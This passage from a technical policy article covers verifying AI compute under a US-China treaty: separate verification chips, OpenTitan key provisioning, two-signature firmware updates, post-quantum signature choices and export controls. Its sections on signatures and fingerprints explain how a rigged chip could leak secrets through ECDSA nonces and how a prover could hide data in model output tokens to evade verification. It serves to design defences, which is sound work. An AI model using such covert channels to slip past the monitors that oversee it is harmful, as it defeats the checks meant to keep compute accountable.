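The only parts both sides must trust are the optical ones and the physical barriers around them. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to replace, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice. Some people call this arrangement a "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two parties is made of glass.

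### Why signatures are harder to compare

The United States would also like proof that each hash came from its own chip, so the chip should sign it. This is a problem for China, whose chip can recompute the hash but not the signature, because it lacks the American private key. Even with the key, China's chip could not reliably reproduce the signature in many schemes, because each message has an enormous number of valid signatures.

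ECDSA, a widely used scheme, shows why. Let d be the private key and h the hash of the message. The scheme also has a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve and a large public number n. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number k and computes

r = the x-coordinate of kG, modulo n

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd), modulo n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). A different k gives a different pair that is equally valid, so two honest chips signing the same message with the same key would almost never produce matching signatures.

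A rigged chip can use this freedom to send hidden data. To send eight secret bits, it tries new values of k until the last eight bits of r match them, which takes about 256 attempts on average. At one signature per second, it could leak about 86 kilobytes a day, enough for thousands of encryption keys. If the United States knows its own chip's private key d, it can recover k from the signature as s<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd), so the chip could use k itself to carry about 32 bytes of encrypted secrets in every signature. The signatures would pass every ordinary check and look random to the Chinese.

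*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in network traffic. Some fields in a data packet, such as a connection's starting sequence number, must be unpredictable to prevent hijacking, but whoever chooses their values could hide data in them. In the paper's solution, each side's device picks a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both devices then reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one side is honest, and both sides can check that the packets use it.

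The same method would be unsafe for a signature, because anyone who learns k can calculate the private key as r<sup>−1</sup>(sk − h). The American chip could instead pick a secret number k<sub>1</sub> and send China only the point k<sub>1</sub>G, from which nobody can feasibly work out k<sub>1</sub>. China would reply with its own random number k<sub>2</sub>, and the chip would sign with k<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>. China could then check that r came from k<sub>1</sub>G + k<sub>2</sub>G, so the chip could no longer steer the result, and China would not learn the key. Some Bitcoin hardware wallets use a version of this method.

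Another solution is a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. RSA with fixed padding has this property if the key is properly formed, and China could check the signature with the public key alone. However, a large quantum computer could forge RSA signatures. Schemes such as Ed25519 don't solve the problem. They derive the random number from the key and the message, so a chip that follows this rule always gives the same signature for the same message, but someone without the private key cannot tell whether the chip followed it.

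None of these methods closes the channel completely. A chip can still reveal one bit by choosing whether to give a wrong answer. Cankaya's draft suggests that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if a device exceeds it.

### From fingerprints to audits

A hash proves that particular data passed through the fibre, but not that the treaty allowed the work behind it. In Cankaya's system, the verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must load the original data, the model and the settings into a sealed area of its own data centre. Three small computer clusters there repeat the work, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. If all three agree, they release a short verdict. If not, nothing leaves the sealed area and an investigation begins.

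As with sampling chips, about 300 clean checks would give the verifier 95% confidence that less than 1% of the work broke the rules, whatever the size of the data centre.

Repeating AI work requires fast accelerators, the chips that nobody can verify. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted chip supervise an untrusted accelerator. The small chip gives the accelerator the inputs but not the prover's claimed answer, then compares the accelerator's result with that answer itself. A sabotaged accelerator cannot fake a match without the claimed answer. An open root of trust could also serve as the supervising chip, since that chip needs to be simple and secure.

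### How strong is the case for separate chips?

Cankaya recommends that the field "strongly de-prioritizes" building processors that two rival states can both trust. The recommendation covers general-purpose processors and AI accelerators, so it does not directly rule out a small root of trust. But Cankaya also argues in the draft that no digital part of a verification system needs mutual trust, which would make a shared root of trust unnecessary too.

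One reason Cankaya gives against relying on a shared chip is the doping trojan. Another is that a secure processor is not enough, because the device that turns light into bits contains a complex signal processor of its own. Cankaya also points to the poor record of attempts to build shared electronics for nuclear arms control. A shared chip would take years, while Cankaya's system is meant to use ordinary parts that technicians could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

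A state that wants to cheat and stay in the treaty must escape detection every time it cheats, so several imperfect checks may be enough to deter it.

The best argument for cross-checking, though, is that it works against the one attack that defeats sampling. If an American foundry altered every American chip in a way no microscope could detect, China would still notice as soon as a chip sent out the wrong hash. Cankaya and colleagues add that nobody can patch a hardware trojan after installation, so it is safer not to depend on finding it.

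The system has not been tested at full speed. The team's Python simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, but without this system of mutual checks. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

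They also found that matching hashes leave a large gap. AI models choose words partly at random, and small rounding differences make their output hard to reproduce exactly, so a cheating prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or piece of a word. A cluster of 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, and the team thinks exact replay could nearly eliminate the leak. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, which also doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware, measures how well a permitted computation predicts each token. Better predictions leave less room for hidden data. A shared chip watching the same traffic would face the same problem, so the leak is not a reason to go back to a shared chip.

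Separate chips depend more on the security of the building around them. A prover that can send data by radio or through the power lines can bypass the splitters. A shared chip sealed in with each accelerator would rely more on its enclosure and less on guards and sensors throughout the data centre. Secret data centres would defeat either approach. A reader of the forum version of Cankaya's draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, raised this objection, and Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was essential but outside the proposal's scope.

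Disagreements between the chips could be the hardest problem in daily use. A mismatch might come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and the hash alone cannot show which. Either government could also deliberately cause mismatches to block evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest three processors and a two-thirds vote, which would keep the system running if one failed, though they warn that extra processors may create more opportunities for sabotage. A two-thirds vote would also let a message out with only two chips' approval, so China could lose its secrets if the third party sided with the United States. It would be safer to require unanimity before anything leaves the data centre, and to use the third chip only to help identify which device was wrong.

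The table compares what each side must trust and who suffers if that trust is misplaced. For two foundries, it assumes that each country installs its own chips.

| Arrangement | What each side must trust | Failure that harms the prover | Failure that harms the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foundry | The foundry's machines and staff, and the observers | A hidden backdoor leaks secrets | A hidden backdoor falsifies records |
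| Two foundries | The prover trusts the published design; the verifier also trusts its tests of the prover's chips | The verifier knows of a flaw in the design that the prover missed | The prover alters every chip in a way the tests miss |
| Separate chips | Its own chip, the optical parts and the physical security of the site | The verifier can control the prover's chip and its own | The prover sends data around the splitters, or uses false faults to block evidence |

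### What an open design still adds

Separate chips will produce matching hashes only if they include the same bytes, in the same order, and put the same number of packets into each hash. If one chip includes a single padding byte that the other ignores, the hashes will be completely different, and an innocent mistake will look like cheating. Cankaya lists the grouping of packets as an open question that the two sides would need to settle with a fixed rule. A published specification, with sample inputs and their correct hashes, would let each side test its chip before installing it.

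An open design could also save work. Under this arrangement, neither government has to audit the other's chip, but each still has to build one it trusts. American and Chinese engineers could both start from OpenTitan's hashing circuits and test software. A third party, or a smaller country with no suitable foundry, would benefit more. Many countries could share the work of searching a published design for backdoors, a task Baker and colleagues treat as separate from checking the silicon.

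Each side could load the published design onto FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that OpenTitan's developers already use for testing, without waiting for a foundry to manufacture it. Petrie and Aarne note that an FPGA's regular structure may make it easier to inspect. Engineers can also arrange the same logic differently on each FPGA, so someone who planted a trojan in the chip at the factory would not know where the key would be.

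Both chips could inherit the same flaw. Suppose the hashing circuit in the published code has a defect that makes it output a chosen value after a secret sequence of bytes. If American intelligence knows about the defect and China does not, the United States could trigger it in both chips, which would then agree on a false hash containing stolen data. Cankaya warns that cross-checking works only if the devices have different vulnerabilities, and recommends using separate suppliers and sharing as little code as possible.

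Suppose, for illustration, that each chip has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that the other side can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both chips have one is one in a million. If a tenth of the flaws come from shared design code, the chance rises to about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Even a small amount of sharing can therefore remove most of the benefit of a second chip.

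The two sides could reduce the risk by sharing the specification and the sample inputs but not the circuits. One side could use OpenTitan's hashing block while the other designed its own from the same specification. Each chip could also compute two hashes, one with an international algorithm and one with SM3, the Chinese standard, so that a weakness in one algorithm would not be enough to defeat the check. Separate teams can still misread a specification in the same way, but they are much less likely to reproduce a backdoor hidden in someone else's code.

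Placing two chips on opposite sides of a splitter won't work for every measurement. The monthly count of an accelerator's operations, for example, might depend on electrical signals inside a sealed package, where there is no fibre to split. The parties could instead put an American chip and a Chinese chip in the same enclosure and connect both to the same wires. Both sides would still have to trust the circuit that compares the chips' answers before releasing a result. But a circuit that only compares two streams of bits needs very few gates, so the parties could build it with large, older-generation transistors and inspect it far more thoroughly than a complete root of trust.

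## Keys, signatures and firmware updates

A prover can falsify a chip's records even if the chip matches the published design exactly. Suppose a verification chip has counted 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a month when the treaty allows 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A prover with a copy of the chip's private key can sign a record of 1.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> on an ordinary laptop. A prover who can approve firmware without anyone else's agreement can install a program that stops counting early.

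### How OpenTitan builds a chip's identity

An OpenTitan chip computes its signing keys in stages, using a one-way function. Someone who learns a later key cannot work back to an earlier one. In simplified form, with F as the one-way function, OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* gives these stages for attestation:

creator root key = F(device root key, hardware secret, ROM hash, health state, device identifier, settings)

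owner intermediate key = F(creator root key, creator seed, ROM extension)

owner key = F(owner intermediate key, owner seed, owner's firmware)

The Silicon Creator loads the device root key and the creator seed during manufacture, after which software cannot read them. The hardware secret is a number built into the gates. The owner seed dates from the moment an owner takes over the chip. Most of the other inputs describe the chip's code and condition. (The ROM extension enters one stage later here than in OpenTitan's early overview of secure boot.)

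Each stage also produces an identity, a pair of public and private keys. The Creator vouches for the first identity in a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the creator identity then certifies the owner identity, which certifies the key that signs attestations. A verifier follows these certificates back to the Creator.

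The whole chain therefore depends on a few secret numbers. Someone at the factory who kept the device root key and knew the hardware secret could recompute the creator identity, because the remaining inputs are public or easy to find out, and then certify a chip that did not exist. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) notes that users of today's secure processors have to trust, among other things, that nobody has done this, and sets researchers the goal of a root secret that no party ever knows.

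Bellemare prefers a physical unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny random differences between transistors into a number unique to each chip. The chip regenerates the number whenever it starts, so an attacker has no stored key to photograph. However, neither government can contribute to the number, and a dishonest foundry could substitute a circuit whose output it could predict.

### Ownership transfer and its limits

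OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes how a chip passes to a new owner. The current owner erases its secrets and sends the chip a signed command to unlock. The new owner generates its own keys and gives the public keys to the current owner or the Creator, who signs them. The chip checks the signature, generates a new owner seed at random and stores the new keys. Once the new owner's code has started successfully, the chip disables the old owner's keys.

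Google presents this as a way to avoid co-signing, in which a customer's update also needs the supplier's signature. The owner gets "full control" of its own update schedule. The Creator can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip, but it cannot unlock a chip that already has an owner.

However, the ROM extension enforces that rule, and the Creator signs the ROM extension, so a Creator who could get a new version installed could leave the rule out. The ROM extension can also read the owner seed. Ownership transfer gives a customer control over its own programs, but the customer still has to trust the Creator.

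Full control by one owner is a problem under a treaty. If the prover owned the chip, it could replace the counting program at any time. The verifier would see an unfamiliar fingerprint at the next attestation, but would already have lost part of the count. If the verifier owned the chip, the prover would have to worry about every update. OpenTitan's fixed-owner mode suits a treaty better. It disables ownership transfer and puts the keys for checking the owner's first program in the ROM extension. If the chip accepted a ROM extension only with both governments' signatures, neither government could change those keys alone.

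### One joint provisioning session

OpenTitan uses separate secrets, so each government could contribute one. American and Chinese engineers could meet to do this with inspected chips that still allow testing.

1. Both teams build the loading program from its public source code, confirm that they have the same file, and watch a computer send it to the chip.
2. The American team connects its own small device and loads a random 256-bit number as the device root key. The Chinese team has disconnected its instruments.
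3. The teams swap places, and the Chinese team loads its own random number as the creator seed.
4. The chip generates the owner seed from its own noise source.
5. The teams load the public keys that the chip will use to check firmware. They then move it into the production state.
6. The chip derives its signing key and outputs the public half. Each team sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign, checks the answer, and enters the device identifier and public key in a list that both governments sign.

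| Item | Who supplies it | Who knows it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Device root key | United States | United States |
| Creator seed | China | China |
| Owner seed | The chip | Nobody |
| Private signing key | The chip | Nobody |
| Public keys and device identifier | The chip and both teams | Both governments |

The signing key depends on all three secrets. Even if the designer of the noise source could predict the owner seed, neither government could compute the key without the other's number.

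The session has two weak points. The first is that OpenTitan hides the secrets from software only once this set-up is complete, so a malicious loading program could read the American number during step 3. Both teams must therefore check the program first. A purpose-built chip could hide each number as soon as it was stored. The second is that the creator identity depends on the American number but not the Chinese one, so the United States might be able to compute it and certify false chips. Both governments should therefore rely on the joint list instead of the usual certificates.

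The prover will later have the chip in its own building and will already know one of the three secrets. It would still have to extract the other two from the silicon. OpenTitan scrambles stored secrets to make this harder, but the tamper sensors and the sealed enclosure would have to provide most of the protection.

### An update that needs two signatures

The most direct rule is for the ROM to hold a public key from each government and start only releases with valid signatures from both. The rule has to begin in the ROM because, if only the ROM extension enforced it, whoever signed the ROM extension could remove it. Nobody can change Earl Grey's ROM after manufacture, so adding the rule would require a new version of the chip.

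Earl Grey's existing ROM could be used to require both governments' consent to a firmware update. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* specifies a hybrid check with two kinds of signature, ECDSA on the P-256 elliptic curve and SLH-DSA, and each government could hold one of the two private keys. A hybrid is meant to stay secure if one algorithm fails, but with the keys divided this way, a government that could break the other's algorithm would no longer need the other's consent.

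The parties could also split a single key. In RSA, the signature on a message hash h is h<sup>d</sup> mod N, where d is the private key and N is public. If the United States holds d<sub>1</sub> and China holds d<sub>2</sub>, with d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> = d, each raises h to its own share, and they multiply the results:

h<sup>d<sub>1</sub></sup> × h<sup>d<sub>2</sub></sup> = h<sup>d</sup> (mod N)

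If the US and China each hold a share of the RSA private exponent d, they can jointly produce an ordinary RSA signature, which the chip can check without new circuits. The two sides would have to generate the key jointly, because anyone who had ever held all of d could keep a copy. SLH-DSA has no comparable arithmetic for splitting a key, so with that algorithm it is more practical for each side to sign separately.

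Suppose a researcher finds that the counting program misses operations when an accelerator switches to a less precise number format. An engineer publishes a fix of a few lines, and both teams review it. They then have to make sure that the file the chip will run was built from the code they reviewed.

Each team compiles the source code on its own computers and computes a hash of the resulting file. If the hashes match, neither team has slipped anything into its build. Ordinary builds often produce different hashes for harmless reasons, such as a date or a folder name that the compiler copies into the file. To make a build reproducible, the developers have to remove these differences and specify the exact version of every tool.

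Matching files could still contain a backdoor if both teams used the same sabotaged compiler. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new copies of itself, with no trace in the source code. To check for this, each team can compile the compiler's source with a different older compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. The teams' first versions will differ because different compilers translate code differently, but their second versions should be identical. If one of the older compilers was sabotaged, the second versions would differ, unless the other had the same backdoor.

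The teams then test the release on spare chips, and each government signs it on a computer that has never been connected to a network. After a chip starts the new release, the verifier can check its next attestation against the hash computed by the verifier's own engineers.

The new firmware changes the owner key, so the chip no longer matches the list from the provisioning session. OpenTitan also derives a parallel set of "sealing" keys, meant to protect stored data, which can stay the same through approved updates. If the governments had registered a signing key derived from that set, the chip could use it to sign its new attestation key. Otherwise, inspectors would have to re-register every chip after each update.

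### If one side refuses or leaves

Requiring both governments to sign firmware updates gives each a veto over repairs. If a program undercounts and the prover refuses to sign the fix, the chips will keep running the faulty version. The verifier cannot force the update, but it can use attestation to check which version is running and stop accepting records from the faulty one after an agreed deadline. It would then have no evidence from those chips and would need inspectors on site.

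The verifier could also refuse to fix a flaw that exposes the prover's secrets. The prover would need protection at once, so the two governments could sign a fallback program in advance. This program would only erase the working memory and report that counting had stopped. Either side could switch to it without the other's consent. The prover could abuse it to avoid being counted, but the gap would be obvious.

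A third party could hold an emergency key, with any two of the three signatures being enough. This would prevent deadlock, but it would also let two parties combine against the other, as a two-thirds vote among chips would. A safer version would limit the emergency key to starting the fallback program.

A state that leaves the agreement keeps the chips in its buildings. It cannot install new firmware without the other side's signature, but it can disconnect the chips, and the other government would then delete their keys from its list. Withdrawal is much more dangerous if the chips can also switch off accelerators, because the remaining party could withhold a necessary update as a threat. A prover would therefore have good reason to accept a chip that only counts but reject one that can also shut down its hardware.

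The governments also need a way to replace a stolen signing key. Earl Grey has four slots for each kind of boot key. The first is for testing and repair, and the other three are for normal use. A slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, but never back. With one SLH-DSA key for each government, only one normal-use slot would be left as a spare. Each of these keys takes 40 bytes, so a joint chip could have room for more slots. Revoking a key should also require both governments' signatures, because a chip with no valid keys left would not start. During provisioning, both teams should check that no slot contains a development key, since some of these allow debugging of the ROM and the ROM extension.

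### American and Chinese algorithms

OpenTitan implements algorithms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has standardised. China has its own for the same tasks.

| Task | OpenTitan | Chinese standard | What Earl Grey would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | ECDSA on P-256, RSA | SM2, on a different 256-bit curve | A new program for the OTBN accelerator |
| Hashing | SHA-2 and SHA-3 | SM3, with a 256-bit result | Software on the Ibex core |
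| Encryption | AES, with keys of up to 256 bits | SM4, with 128-bit keys | Software on the Ibex core |

One chip could carry both sets of algorithms. Engineers have tested the international trusted platform module interface with Chinese algorithms on RISC-V, and Earl Grey could run all three Chinese algorithms in its owner's code. The software versions of SM3 and SM4 would be slower than dedicated circuits. SM4 would also need its own masking, because the AES circuit's protection would not cover it.

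The lower layers are harder to change. The key manager and the circuit that measures the ROM use SHA-3 in hardware, and the ROM can verify only signatures that use the algorithms in its fixed code. If Beijing required Chinese algorithms from the first instruction onward, the chip would need a new ROM, several new circuits and a Chinese certification. OpenTitan is designed to comply with American and European certification schemes, and its website mentions no Chinese one.

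Requiring an American and a Chinese signature on each release would reassure each government that the other's algorithm contained no deliberate weakness. But P-256 and SM2 are both elliptic-curve schemes of the same size, so a large quantum computer would break both, and a better conventional attack on one might well work on the other.

### New doubts about P-256

This danger became more immediate in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies had reported the findings to the US government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

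A few days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded from the agency's advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's older guidance already preferred a larger curve and long RSA keys. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that a source told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256, a 256-bit curve, was broken, but Schneier did not know the details. This evidence is indirect, but it is strong enough that a new treaty chip should not rely on P-256 alone.

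The secrecy of the findings matters as much as the weakness, because the US government has seen them and Chinese cryptographers have not. If Valsorda is right, American officials might eventually be able to forge P-256 signatures while Chinese officials still could not assess the risk. Under the shortcut that gives each government one of Earl Grey's two boot keys, China could not safely hold the P-256 key.

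The SLH-DSA half of the hybrid check protects Earl Grey's secure boot even if P-256 is broken, but other functions lack this backup. The keys for unlocking a chip and endorsing its next owner use P-256 alone, which is another reason to switch ownership transfer off. Google has promised post-quantum attestation only in the second generation of OpenTitan. Until then, the owner's code could sign records with SLH-DSA in software, using a key that both governments had registered directly.

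### Hash-based signatures

The security of SLH-DSA relies only on the strength of a hash function. In the simplest hash-based scheme, the signer publishes the hashes of many secret numbers, then signs a message by revealing the numbers that correspond to its bits. Nobody can forge a signature on a different message without reversing some of the hashes whose numbers are still secret. Each set of secret numbers can safely sign only one message, so SLH-DSA uses trees of hashes to link an enormous number of sets to a single 32-byte public key.

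The signatures that provide this security are large and slow to make. In the version Earl Grey uses, a signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. Checking one is quick, which suits secure boot, but making one takes about two million hash computations. At 100 clock cycles per hash, Earl Grey would need about two seconds per signature, which is fine for a monthly record but awkward for an exchange every few seconds.

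OpenTitan also supports a variant with shorter signatures for keys that sign no more than about a million messages. Two governments would never issue that many firmware releases. NIST published draft parameters for such limited-use keys in April 2026.

Hash-based signatures also let the two sides avoid choosing between national algorithms. They work with any good hash function, so the American signature could use SHA-256 and the Chinese one SM3. A forger would have to break both hash functions, and neither government would depend on the other's. The SM3 version would be outside NIST's standard, so the two sides would need to agree on a full specification and test it.

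### Lattices and the results of November 2026

The second generation of OpenTitan will add ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain points are very hard to find. ML-DSA signs much faster than SLH-DSA, so it suits frequent attestation. At the highest security level, an ML-DSA public key takes up 2,592 bytes, more than Earl Grey's entire one-time-programmable memory, so a chip with the same amount of this memory would have to store a hash of the key and receive the full key with the firmware.

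The NIST schemes use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure to save space, but this structure also gives attackers more to exploit. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm, found with an internal AI model, that exploits it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the algorithm's running time as quasi-polynomial. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the time grows roughly like n<sup>log n</sup>, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

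The result does not break the standards. Attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, and older attacks, already infeasible in practice, need less computation. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, whereas the new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements soon and does not know whether they will threaten the standards.

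NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should aggressively speed up adoption. It also called for cryptographers to urgently re-evaluate their projections, given what AI can now do. This is reassuring enough for a laptop, because an update can usually replace an algorithm, but a treaty chip might stay in service for ten years with a ROM that nobody can alter.

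China has been choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. In February 2025, its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited designs from around the world for new public-key schemes, hash functions and block ciphers. Schemes based on structured lattices won the top prizes in an earlier Chinese competition, which ended in 2020. If China standardises a similar scheme, pairing it with ML-DSA would protect against a deliberate weakness in either one, but a better attack on structured lattices could weaken both.

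The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace. On a treaty chip, the ROM could check two SLH-DSA signatures, one from each government. The counting program could sign frequent attestations with ML-DSA and, once a day, sign a hash of all the attestations with SLH-DSA. If someone later broke ML-DSA, the daily signatures would still protect the record, and the governments could install a replacement through an ordinary two-signature update.

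Earl Grey cannot do all of this without a new ROM. The NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This warning is a reason to use today's Earl Grey for trials and to settle the signature rules before ordering chips for a treaty.

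## Export controls and the dispute over RISC-V

A joint root of trust would require American and Chinese engineers to exchange design files, foundry data and finished chips, and both governments restrict some of these exchanges. The dispute in Washington has been about RISC-V, which no US rule appears to restrict. The rules most likely to obstruct a joint project cover unpublished encryption technology and blacklisted Chinese organisations, and they apply regardless of the chip's instruction set.

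### Calls to restrict American work on RISC-V

In October 2023, two Republican House committee chairmen and a senator from each party urged the Biden administration to act on RISC-V, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House Select Committee on China, wanted every American person and company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Michael McCaul of the Foreign Affairs Committee said he would pursue legislation if the Commerce Department did nothing.

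A bipartisan letter published by the House Select Committee on China (2023) followed on 1 November. Its signatories argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allowed the department to require such licences. They also wanted the United States to develop RISC-V with its allies and keep the benefits from China.

The department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether it had suitable powers to address them, as Free Malaysia Today's *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology* (2024) reports. The department added that it had to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that work on RISC-V. It does not appear to have published the result.

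Mark Warner, the Democratic senator in the 2023 group, tried a narrower approach in September 2025. He wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, objecting that RISC-V International's board included Huawei and Phytium (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Both companies are on the US Entity List, so American exporters generally need a licence to send them anything covered by the export rules. Warner asked BIS to consider requiring licences for American contributions to open projects in which such companies have governance roles.

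OpenTitan has no mainland Chinese partners, so Warner's proposal would not affect it today. A joint US-China project would give Chinese organisations a share of control. If one of them were on the Entity List, the proposal could require licences for American contributions that currently need none.

Congress has since concentrated on AI chips and the machines that make them. In March 2026, a House committee approved a bill against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The next month, members of both parties introduced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, which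 the select committee welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

None of these measures targets an instruction set, and no published US rule appeared to restrict RISC-V itself as of early December 2026. BIS can also impose licence requirements through private letters to individual companies, so the public record may be incomplete.

### Would restrictions slow China down?

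The best argument for restrictions concerns engineering work more than the text of the standard. An instruction set becomes useful when people write compilers, test suites and extensions for it, and the 2023 letter says American engineers reportedly do much of this work. Chinese companies can use the results without paying. The Washington Times cites Nvidia's plan to make CUDA, its programming software for accelerators, work with RISC-V processors, which would also benefit Chinese companies that make them.

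RISC-V also weakens US export controls. The US government can stop a company from licensing a proprietary architecture to a Chinese customer, but nobody needs a licence to use RISC-V. The 2023 letter cites Biren, a Chinese AI chip company on the Entity List that was reportedly working with RISC-V. According to CSIS, Serge Leef, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought it "not unlikely" that RISC-V could save China 20 years of engineering.

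The usual reply is that the United States cannot take the standard back, because a Swiss organisation publishes it and China already has copies. CSET concludes that the only clear option for BIS is to restrict what Americans do, and doubts that this would hold China back much. It also notes that specialised AI chips usually have proprietary instruction sets, so RISC-V does little to help China get around the controls on those chips. RISC-V could help more if the United States extended its controls to general-purpose processors.

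Withdrawal would also have drawbacks. When the United States restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, American companies had to leave some telecoms standards meetings, and BIS later created an exemption to let them return. CSET expects Americans to lose influence in a similar way if they leave RISC-V, and warns that start-ups might move abroad. Jack Kang of SiFive, an American company that sells RISC-V designs, told Reuters that a ban would be like "banning us from working on the internet". SiFive would lose business under a ban, but CSIS, which does not sell chips, also expects American companies to lose influence while development continues elsewhere.

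These replies are convincing about publication but less so about know-how. Even when companies keep their designs private, their engineers learn from each other in working groups, and a licence requirement could reduce that exchange. But neither Leef nor the 2023 letter measures how much China's progress depends on American help. China has hundreds of researchers working on RISC-V, so cutting off that help would probably cause a delay at most.

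RISC-V also leaves China dependent on American suppliers for other parts of chip design. *Tech war* (Pan, 2022) reports experts' warnings that RISC-V cannot protect Chinese companies from sanctions because American companies dominate chip-design software. In May 2025, BIS told the main suppliers of this software that they needed licences to sell it to China, but it withdrew the requirement about five weeks later.

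A blanket licence requirement for RISC-V work would also cover a joint root of trust, although such a chip would be far too slow to train an AI model. Supporters of restrictions could avoid this by exempting simple security chips, but none of their proposals do.

### What the US rules control

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Section numbers here refer to the regulations as of 2025. BIS amends the regulations often, so a project would need to check each section.

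Published information is mostly exempt. Under §734.7, information counts as published once the public can access it and share it without restriction, for example through a website or an open conference. The exemption also covers a draft that an American sends to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it. Section 734.8 also exempts fundamental research if it is intended for publication and the researchers have not agreed to keep it secret. Warner's letter acknowledges that BIS has historically treated most open-source technology as outside the regulations.

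A special rule for encryption, §742.15(b), exempts published source code from US export controls. Since 2021, developers have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is "non-standard". The Chinese algorithms SM2, SM3 and SM4 are public and appear in international standards, so adding them to OpenTitan should not require a notice.

Export rules for unpublished technology depend on its entry in the Commerce Control List, who receives it and how they will use it. Entry 5E002 covers technology for encryption products, which generally requires a licence for China. Entry 3E002 covers technology for some processor cores with powerful arithmetic units, and is probably one of the "narrow circumstances" in which CSET says US rules control chip architecture. OpenTitan's Ibex core is far too simple to fall under 3E002. A larger processor that monitors an accelerator's traffic might be covered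 if it can perform several floating-point calculations at once.

Under §734.13, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. This is the "deemed export" rule that Warner wanted BIS to use. It generally does not apply to American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were born.

The Entity List rules in §744.11 are stricter. They can require a licence even for technology that unlisted Chinese companies could receive without one. Many obvious partners for a joint chip are on the list. They include Huawei and Phytium, which helped draft China's specification for trusted control modules. The foundry SMIC and the Institute of Computing Technology, which started the XiangShan processor, are also listed. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by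 those on the list. BIS suspended the rule for a year that November, so a project would have to check whether it is back in force.

The exemption BIS created after the Huawei episode covers much standards work, including some encryption technology, even when companies on the Entity List take part. But it applies only to voluntary standards that the participants intend to publish. Both governments would have to follow the specification for a treaty chip, so the exemption might not cover their work on it.

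### China's draft of October 2026

China's export controls sort technology into three groups. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, companies need a licence to export technology that the official catalogue lists as restricted, and they cannot export technology it lists as prohibited. They may freely export technology that is not in the catalogue if they file the contract with the Ministry of Commerce. The government revises the catalogue regularly. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), the July 2025 revision added methods for making lithium-ion batteries.

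On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export controls in Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists design technology for AI chips with stacked or side-by-side components among the restricted items.

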